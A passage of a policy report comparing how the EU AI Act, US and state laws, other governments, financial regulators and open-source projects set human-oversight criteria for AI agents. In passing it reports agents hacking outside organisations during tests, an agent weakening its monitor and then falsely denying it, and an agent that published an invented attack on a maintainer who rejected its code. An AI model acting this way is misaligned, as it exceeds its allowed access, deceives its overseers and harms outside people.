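| Coding agent that runs on a leading general-purpose model | Rules apply to the model, but the agent has no Article 14 duty |
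| Purchasing agent that runs on a small, specialised model | Neither set of rules applies |

The provider decides whether its system counts as high-risk, and authorities can challenge that decision. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has a reason to exclude recruitment from the stated uses of its general office agent. If an employer uses the agent for recruitment anyway, the employer can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The employer would then have to prove, without that help, that the agent meets Article 14.

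The guidelines could reduce this problem by making a token exclusion ineffective. But they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, expected the final version by the end of the year.

The rules for general-purpose models apply to the company that develops the model, whatever an agent built on it does. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training used more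 than 10²⁵ computing operations.

These duties cover roughly the same large-scale harms as the companies' safety frameworks. They could apply to a model that helps agents break into hospitals across Europe, but they do not require anyone to check whether a purchasing agent has ordered the wrong valve, even if that agent runs on the same model.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

In May 2023 the Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards in working groups, which experts usually join through their national body. The national bodies then collect public comments and vote on the draft in a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows.

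A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission does this only after reviewing whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. The presumption of compliance then applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

Standards remain voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in another way. For some regulated products, though, the choice also affects who assesses compliance. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or Commission specifications that cover all the high-risk requirements, including oversight.

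The standards are late, so in October 2025 the two organisations decided that they can skip the formal vote on a delayed AI draft if the enquiry vote is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and says the enquiry stays open to all national members and stakeholders. The organisations would address comments from the enquiry in the next version. If a trade union found a serious weakness during the enquiry, the Commission could therefore still cite the uncorrected text, unless its own review caught the problem.

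According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the same decision called for JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. Small groups work faster, but they make it harder for people who weren't already on the committee to join in time.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. That month the Commission answered questions about the diversity of the committee's experts and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC. The case later reached the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. Company experts often know best which tests are practical, and a clause is not necessarily weak because a company employee helped write it. But these experts' employers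 will have to pass the tests, while people affected by AI agents, such as a job applicant whom an agent rejects, are unlikely to know that the committee exists.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications, but only if it has not cited a suitable harmonised standard and does not expect to within a reasonable period. Common specifications create the same presumption of compliance, but a provider that departs from them must show that its solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

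This fallback would put a public institution in charge of the detail. But when the committee writing the standards, which has no power over the Act, missed its deadlines, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and legislators agreed. The Omnibus gives the lack of standards, specifications and guidance as one reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

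### The draft standard on human oversight

The first harmonised standard for the Act sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for meeting the rules. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A provider can use the standard to show that it has a procedure for designing oversight, but not that the oversight works.

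The standard that should fill in Article 14 is still a draft. JTC 21 originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together, but later split them up. The logging draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In August, Germany's standards institute, DIN, released its version of the human oversight draft, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment until 7 October. The planned title of the human oversight part still included transparency in March, but the word is now in neither draft's title.

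The oversight draft sorts measures into retrospective review and two forms of live monitoring, continuous monitoring and intervention after an alert. It has no separate category for prior approval, although its clauses on remote biometric identification cover technical means of blocking any match that nobody has reviewed. Providers may therefore have to rely on the more general clauses on risk to justify prior approval for payments and deletions, where it is most useful.

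Several clauses address difficulties that agents create, including reaction time, overloaded overseers, and situations where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits might meet a requirement on reaction time. When an agent can do damage in seconds, whether its oversight is adequate will depend largely on what the final standard accepts in place of a person.

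The draft also has clauses on testing for automation bias. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests how a provider could run such a test. The standard would need to either set a minimum refusal rate or let each provider choose and defend its own. A single minimum would be easier to enforce but might suit neither a recruitment agent nor a medical device.

Another part of the draft limits how much risk may remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. If the final version keeps a strict limit, a provider could not sell a risky agent and rely on telling the deployer to supervise it carefully.

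### Who checks, and whom a company must tell

For most uses on the Act's list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system before sale. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in a regulated product follows that product's assessment procedure. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in the codes that define which types of system an outside assessor is qualified to examine, but this does not make outside assessment compulsory for agents.

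After sale, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as an OpenAI agent that runs on an OpenAI model. National authorities supervise most others. If an employer bought a recruitment agent from OpenAI, the AI Office would check OpenAI's work under Article 14, while a national authority would check whether the employer had assigned a competent overseer under Article 26. Each authority could find the part it checked acceptable even if OpenAI's design and the employer's oversight arrangements did not work together.

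For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises in the EU, order access to a system and impose fines. It can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding, so a company could risk a penalty for dropping a monitoring rule that was once voluntary. Authorities can also withdraw a product from the market, and people can complain to them.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

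Authorities also depend on companies to report accidents. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers that the AI Office supervises report to that office, which passes the information to a national authority.

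Developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Both duties are owed to authorities, so a company could meet every deadline and still leave an affected organisation as uninformed as Services Australia was, unless another law required a warning.

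### What applies before the high-risk duties

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the high-risk duties for regulated products by a year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
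| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend on whether authorities treat a new underlying model as a significant change. If they do not, a company could sell a recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep improving it for years without meeting Article 14.

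Until December 2027, the maker of the recruitment agent has no duty under Article 14, and the employer using it has none under Article 26. The reporting duty in Article 73 also has little practical effect, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, so the employer cannot leave rejections entirely to the agent without a specific legal ground. The agent's maker must also ensure that candidates who exchange messages with the agent know it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. For a purchasing agent that handles no personal data, the data protection rule does not apply either, and supervision depends mostly on contract, liability law and the deployer's own judgement.

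### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks of gaining them. In early September, it sent requests for information to selected developers of the most advanced models, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

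In October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The cases are OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report on the blog Bot Mutiny, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

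Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of AI before a company puts it on the market or into service, and separately excludes models and systems that exist solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research or prototyping before release. Both incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the research model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The argument that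 the Act does not cover that model is fairly strong on the wording alone.

Article 2's exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such tests as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face. This weakens any argument by the Commission that the exclusion does not apply because the agents reached real servers.

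Bloomberg's sources offered a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU and must assess their systemic risks, including loss of control. If a company cannot contain a similar model in its own laboratory, the Commission could reasonably ask whether the company properly assessed the models it sells. The Commission would then be enforcing a duty that clearly applies, using the escape as evidence. The argument would be stronger if a tested model was already on sale, and weaker if it differed greatly from the company's products.

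A broader reading of the Act would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four arguments for this reading based on the Act's rules on scope, then tests them against the exclusions. Apollo Research concludes in its summary that the Act covers internal use unless a company develops and uses the model only for scientific research, but acknowledges that the question remains open. On this reading, the Act would probably cover a model that helps to write a company's commercial software, but might not cover one that the company runs only in a cybersecurity test.

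OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. But the duties had applied to new models for almost a year by the time of the breach.

If the Court of Justice accepted the research defence in full, the AI Act would not require a model to be monitored during testing, however capable it was. OpenAI could then withdraw its August rule on monitoring and pausing such tests without breaching the Act.

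## How do the United States and other governments set criteria?

The US federal government's main response to the agent breaches of summer 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and Trump signed an order the same day directing federal agencies to use the term.

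Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell AI agents, did not sign.

### What the accord asks of companies

The accord fills two pages, and one of them holds the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. A company that trains and deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should have four layers of control:

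1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

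The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models never meant for release, such as the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach. But the accord sets no reaction times or minimum level of monitoring, and it doesn't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings. It also has no rule on when to warn an outsider, which was the main problem for Services Australia.

Each company mostly sets the standard it is audited against. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. OpenAI had not applied its best monitor to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so an auditor could have found that monitor working as intended while the agents were breaking in. The clause on hacking is firmer because it specifies a result that an auditor can look for. The signatories also agreed to meet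 regularly to write shared standards and best practices, so the companies being audited will also write any more detailed test.

The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would respond. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their products. The commission could in principle pursue a company that signed the accord and then ignored it, but it would have trouble proving that a promise of "robust" controls was false.

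A company that breaks the accord therefore mainly risks its reputation, though it can still be sued for damage its agents do. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorised computer access and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

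### The dispute over self-policing

Trump argues that the companies should police themselves because the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had overtaken the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. Europe's experience gives some support to this concern about speed, since the European Commission asked for AI standards in May 2023 and the one on human oversight is still a draft. By contrast, the six companies could start on the accord's four layers the next day.

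The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text says it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

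Critics doubt that the accord changes much. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of its practices, and that these had not prevented the breaches. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment or what makes an assessor independent, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's text clearly lacks these definitions.

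Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, urging that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards and that independent audits be mandatory. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which helped the groups' case. The accord's second layer depends on executives acting on an internal team's warnings, but the accord does not say what happens when executives refuse.

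The companies know more than officials about how their agents fail, which is a good reason to have them propose tests and supply evidence. The case for letting them alone decide whether they have passed is weaker, because a stricter test would slow their own work.

### The blocked bill and the planned board

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a bill for mandatory review of AI systems. He asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so its defeat does not show whether a majority would have supported it.

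Senate negotiators had been drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

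Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI (Clark, *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. A board or task force would need access to the companies' records and some way to penalise them to police the accord, and the accord gives neither to any public body.

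The US government already had a voluntary framework for frontier models that outsiders could not check. Officials agreed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at a meeting in early August, but kept the rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy about this. Without seeing the criteria, companies cannot prepare for them and critics cannot tell whether they are too weak.

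### NIST's work on agent standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidance but has no power to fine anyone, is working on agents in much more detail. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Under the initiative, NIST supports industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encourages open-source protocols that let agents work together, and funds or conducts research on agents' security and identity.

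In a request for information that closed in March, NIST began by asking how to secure agents against attack and how to limit and monitor what they can access. It also planned listening sessions on what was keeping particular industries from adopting agents.

A concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, open for comment until April, dealt with agent identity and authorisation. Many agents use the login of the person who started them, so a company's records may show that an employee cancelled an order when an agent did it. If the agent has its own identity, the company can see which actions were the agent's, restrict its permissions and revoke its access without locking out the employee. Another draft, released in January, describes good practice for automated benchmark tests of language models. These documents help a deployer control an agent and measure its abilities, but they do not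 specify how many of its actions a person should review.

Guidance like this can become mandatory when someone with power over a company requires it. The law requires federal agencies to protect their information systems, and they do this largely by applying NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST has proposed versions of that catalogue for single AI agents and for groups of agents. If it finishes them, a federal agency that uses an AI agent to make purchases will probably have to apply the relevant controls or explain why they do not fit.

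Government contracts can require private companies to follow NIST's guidance. Defence contracts already require companies that handle sensitive government information to follow a NIST security standard. A contractor that falsely says it complies can face a fraud claim. In 2025 Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle such allegations. The government could add a standard for AI agents to its contracts in the same way, without a new act of Congress.

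The federal government has also set a criterion for its own use of AI. A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies, required human oversight for "high-impact" AI, such as a system whose output is the main basis for a decision about someone's benefits. The oversight has to suit the use, so each agency still decides how much is enough. Agencies had a year to meet the memorandum's minimum practices and then had to stop using any system that fell short, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The accord, by contrast, asks companies to fix problems but never requires them to stop using a system.

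### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover their internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

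New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates similar duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | The developer must publish it and follow it | The developer must publish it and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
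| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law specifies how closely anyone must watch an agent. Each company still writes its own criterion, but the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking the criterion it has published. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how to sort the incident reports it receives.

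One weakness of this method is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Anthropic keeps its legal duties under SB 53 in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its more ambitious plans can stay in the voluntary one. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with billions in revenue, though a finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive customers away.

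SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face breach and the Medicare access probably meet neither threshold. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule might cover the agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, depending on how the state interprets the condition about catastrophic risk.

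As in the EU, even when an incident must be reported, the report goes to the authorities and not to the affected organisation. But SB 53 also requires California to let members of the public report incidents, so an affected organisation that discovers an incident itself can report it.

Federal efforts to override such laws have not yet displaced either of them. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money. Congress could override state laws by statute, and a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The stalled Senate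 draft also included an override. In November, Ziosi still treated SB 53 as a law California was putting into practice, and named New York and Illinois as states that had followed its model.

Overriding state laws would matter more if Congress put nothing in their place. ARI and its co-signatories asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states add to it. Companies would find a single national rule easier to follow, but the federal alternative to SB 53 is currently the accord, which courts cannot enforce as a statute.

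### Singapore, China and the United Kingdom

Singapore has written the most direct guidance on when a person should approve an agent's action, a question the US documents do not answer. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, make named people accountable for it, add technical controls, and train and inform the people who use it.

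It also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before payments, permanent deletions and other high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the purchasing agent, this would mean a person checks any order that is expensive, unusual or from a new supplier. The framework warns about automation bias and advises companies to keep checking whether their human oversight works. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that these checks are necessary.

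The framework is voluntary, and deployers judge their own compliance. A company is not fined for ignoring it but remains legally responsible for what its agents do. A Singaporean court or regulator might consider the framework when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

China relies more on state permission. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, make providers responsible for the content their systems produce. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm with the authorities. They can suspend a service for serious violations. The measures do not apply to a company that uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A consumer shopping agent could therefore need official clearance while a factory's internal purchasing agent would not, even though the factory's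 agent might control more money.

Chinese authorities also issue warnings about particular products. In February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, could expose users to attacks and data leaks if they configured it badly. It advised organisations to check whether their installations were reachable from the internet and to tighten identity checks and access controls. A ministry can issue such advice within days of a product becoming popular, much faster than a standards committee can write requirements. China's data protection law gives individuals more definite protection. If an automated decision significantly affects them, they can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by a machine alone.

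The UK has no general AI statute like the EU's, so existing regulators handle much of the supervision of agents. The Information Commission enforces data protection law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company that makes a significant decision about someone without "meaningful human involvement" must tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene if they ask.

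That phrase works as an oversight criterion. If a recruiter clicks "approve" on 300 rejections an hour, the company will struggle to show that a person was meaningfully involved. But the law does not require a person to be involved in most such decisions, as long as the safeguards are available afterwards. A company may therefore prefer to invest in a good appeals process rather than in prior approval. An appeals process could also serve rejected candidates better, if they know they can appeal.

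In October 2026 the Information Commission made enquiries and opened a call for evidence. These steps help a regulator learn how companies supervise their systems before it sets expectations for them. Until the Commission does so, a British company whose purchasing agent handles no personal data gets little guidance from data protection law, for the same reason as a company in the EU.

### How financial supervisors set their own test

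Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated systems for longer than most other regulators. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the stock market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened that morning, its systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error, but nobody acted on them. OpenAI's staff similarly let their evaluation continue after the June alert.

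The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule the commission had adopted in 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset limits, before they reach the exchange. The broker must control these checks directly and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

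The regulator required that limits exist, that they work before the trade and that a senior person answer for them, but it did not choose Knight's limits itself. These requirements are more specific than "sufficiently" or "appropriate and proportionate", and they do not depend on a person reacting in time. A similar rule for the purchasing agent would require a hard cap on its hourly spending, which would catch forty small duplicate orders that a per-order price threshold would miss.

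Supervisors can also give guidance force without writing a new rule. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. A bank that departs from the authority's guidelines commits no offence, but the authority can consider this when it assesses the bank's risk. In the United States, FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, suggested in its 2026 oversight report that firms consider where a person should review an agent's work, how to track its actions and how to restrict what it can do. Brokers don't have to follow these suggestions, but they must supervise their business, and FINRA's examiners can ask how they do so when an agent does the work.

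The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally but does not supervise firms directly. Its 2026 sound practices on AI do not bind banks or national authorities, but they gain force if a national supervisor adopts them and its examiners begin to ask banks about them.

Financial supervision depends on conditions that do not apply to most deployers of agents. A bank needs a licence, reports continually to its supervisor and employs compliance staff who expect inspections. The company with the purchasing agent may never deal with a regulator. Financial rules also mainly protect markets, depositors and customers, so a bank could meet its supervisor's test for agents and still leave a supplier with no one to call about a cancelled order.

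## What do open-source communities decide?

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change. They cannot issue fines or operating licenses, but the people who run them do make decisions that affect the oversight of AI agents. Maintainers, who accept or reject changes to a project, decide whether agents may take part in it. Developers of open agent software, and of the open protocols that connect agents to tools, decide how easily a deployer can supervise an agent and what happens under the default settings.

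### Which agents may contribute to a project

Anyone can usually propose a change to an open-source project by sending a pull request, which a maintainer reviews. An agent can write one in minutes, but the review still takes a person's time. LLVM's developers, who maintain a toolkit for building the compilers that turn code into working programs, saw a growing volume of "nuisance contributions" made with language models during 2025, according to the project's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

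Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, has one of the strictest rules. Its council voted in April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of language-model tools. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) cites concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, including energy use, harm to workers and spam. Human oversight could address the concern about quality, but not those about energy use or training data. The council can revisit the ban if someone presents a tool that avoids all three problems.

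LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM's project council accepted the rule after a public discussion showed broad community support. The rule bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval, although the council has made an exception for one bot that maintains build files.

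The LLVM project calls unreviewed AI output an "extractive contribution" because it leaves the maintainers to do the checking. Its test is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time needed to review it. This oversight criterion includes the burden on someone other than the deployer, which the purchasing company's comparison of review costs and errors left out. Maintainers apply the test by judgement since, according to the policy, nobody can weigh the factors objectively. If a contributor does not improve a poor submission, moderators can lock the conversation.

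Fedora, another Linux-based system, also restricts reviewers. *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) allows them to use AI for analysis and suggestions but not as the sole or final judge of a contribution's merits. A project that let one agent approve another agent's code would break this rule even if both agents did good work.

Developers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line. An AI assistant that finds a bug must leave the result for a person to check and "must never send anything itself". Contributors also disclose AI help with a tag, which named the model until July 2026. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, argued that naming the model gave companies free advertising and gave maintainers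 little information, so the tag now reads only "Assisted-by: LLM". As a result, maintainers will not be able to use the tags to trace a run of similar faults to one model.

Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, lets contributors use AI to understand code, get ideas and translate comments. Its *Contributing guide* lists using agents to open pull requests or post comments as unacceptable.

| Project | May AI help with a contribution? | May an agent submit it alone? | What must the contributor do? |
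|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | No | No | Work without language-model tools |
| LLVM | Yes | No, apart from one approved bot | Review everything and label substantial AI content |
| Fedora | Yes | No specific rule | Take responsibility, and disclose AI use if a significant part is unedited output |
| Linux kernel | Yes | No | Review the code, sign it off and tag AI help |
| Matplotlib | For some purposes | No | Understand and verify the work, and disclose AI use |

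Projects copy these rules from one another. LLVM took some of its text from a Fedora proposal, and the developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, called a vote in February 2026 on adopting Matplotlib's policy almost word for word. One participant on the NuttX mailing list (2026) wanted softer wording that would let maintainers reject bad submissions from agents without ruling out good ones. The Carpentries, which teaches computing to researchers, bars agents and uses much the same wording as LLVM. Similar rules have spread within months without a standards committee, but this does not show that they work.

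The kernel's policy may be hard to apply consistently. Developer Sasha Levin offered to write it without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Contributors may also never read a policy, as Norman (2026) noted about OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world, in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*. He considered being stricter with pull requests that fail the project's automatic tests, but found that most AI-written ones pass.

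### curl's security reports

Volunteers and paid developers maintain curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began offering rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, and it paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. That share then fell below 5%, so the team had to read over twenty reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven.

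The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. The team also bans and publicly ridicules people who send in worthless AI output, according to *The pressure* and earlier posts on founder Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg thinks bans do little when someone can open a new account the next day, according to LWN, a news site about Linux. In early February he thought ending the rewards might not make much difference either. He later wrote that the flow of such submissions had dropped substantially, but the team had also changed reporting platforms, so the cause is unclear.

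The reports then improved, and from about March 2026 most were detailed and of high quality. They arrived at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on this work and thought he might soon have to cut his hours. Requiring contributors to check AI output would not have relieved this pressure, because much of the work came from correct reports.

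### An agent's attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent Matplotlib a small change to make its code run faster. Willison (2026) notes that the task carried the label "Good first issue", which projects use for simple jobs that help newcomers learn. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request. Matplotlib required a person in the loop for new code, and that person had to show they understood the change.

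The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. According to his account, reprinted by the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but it left the post online and kept sending changes to other projects.

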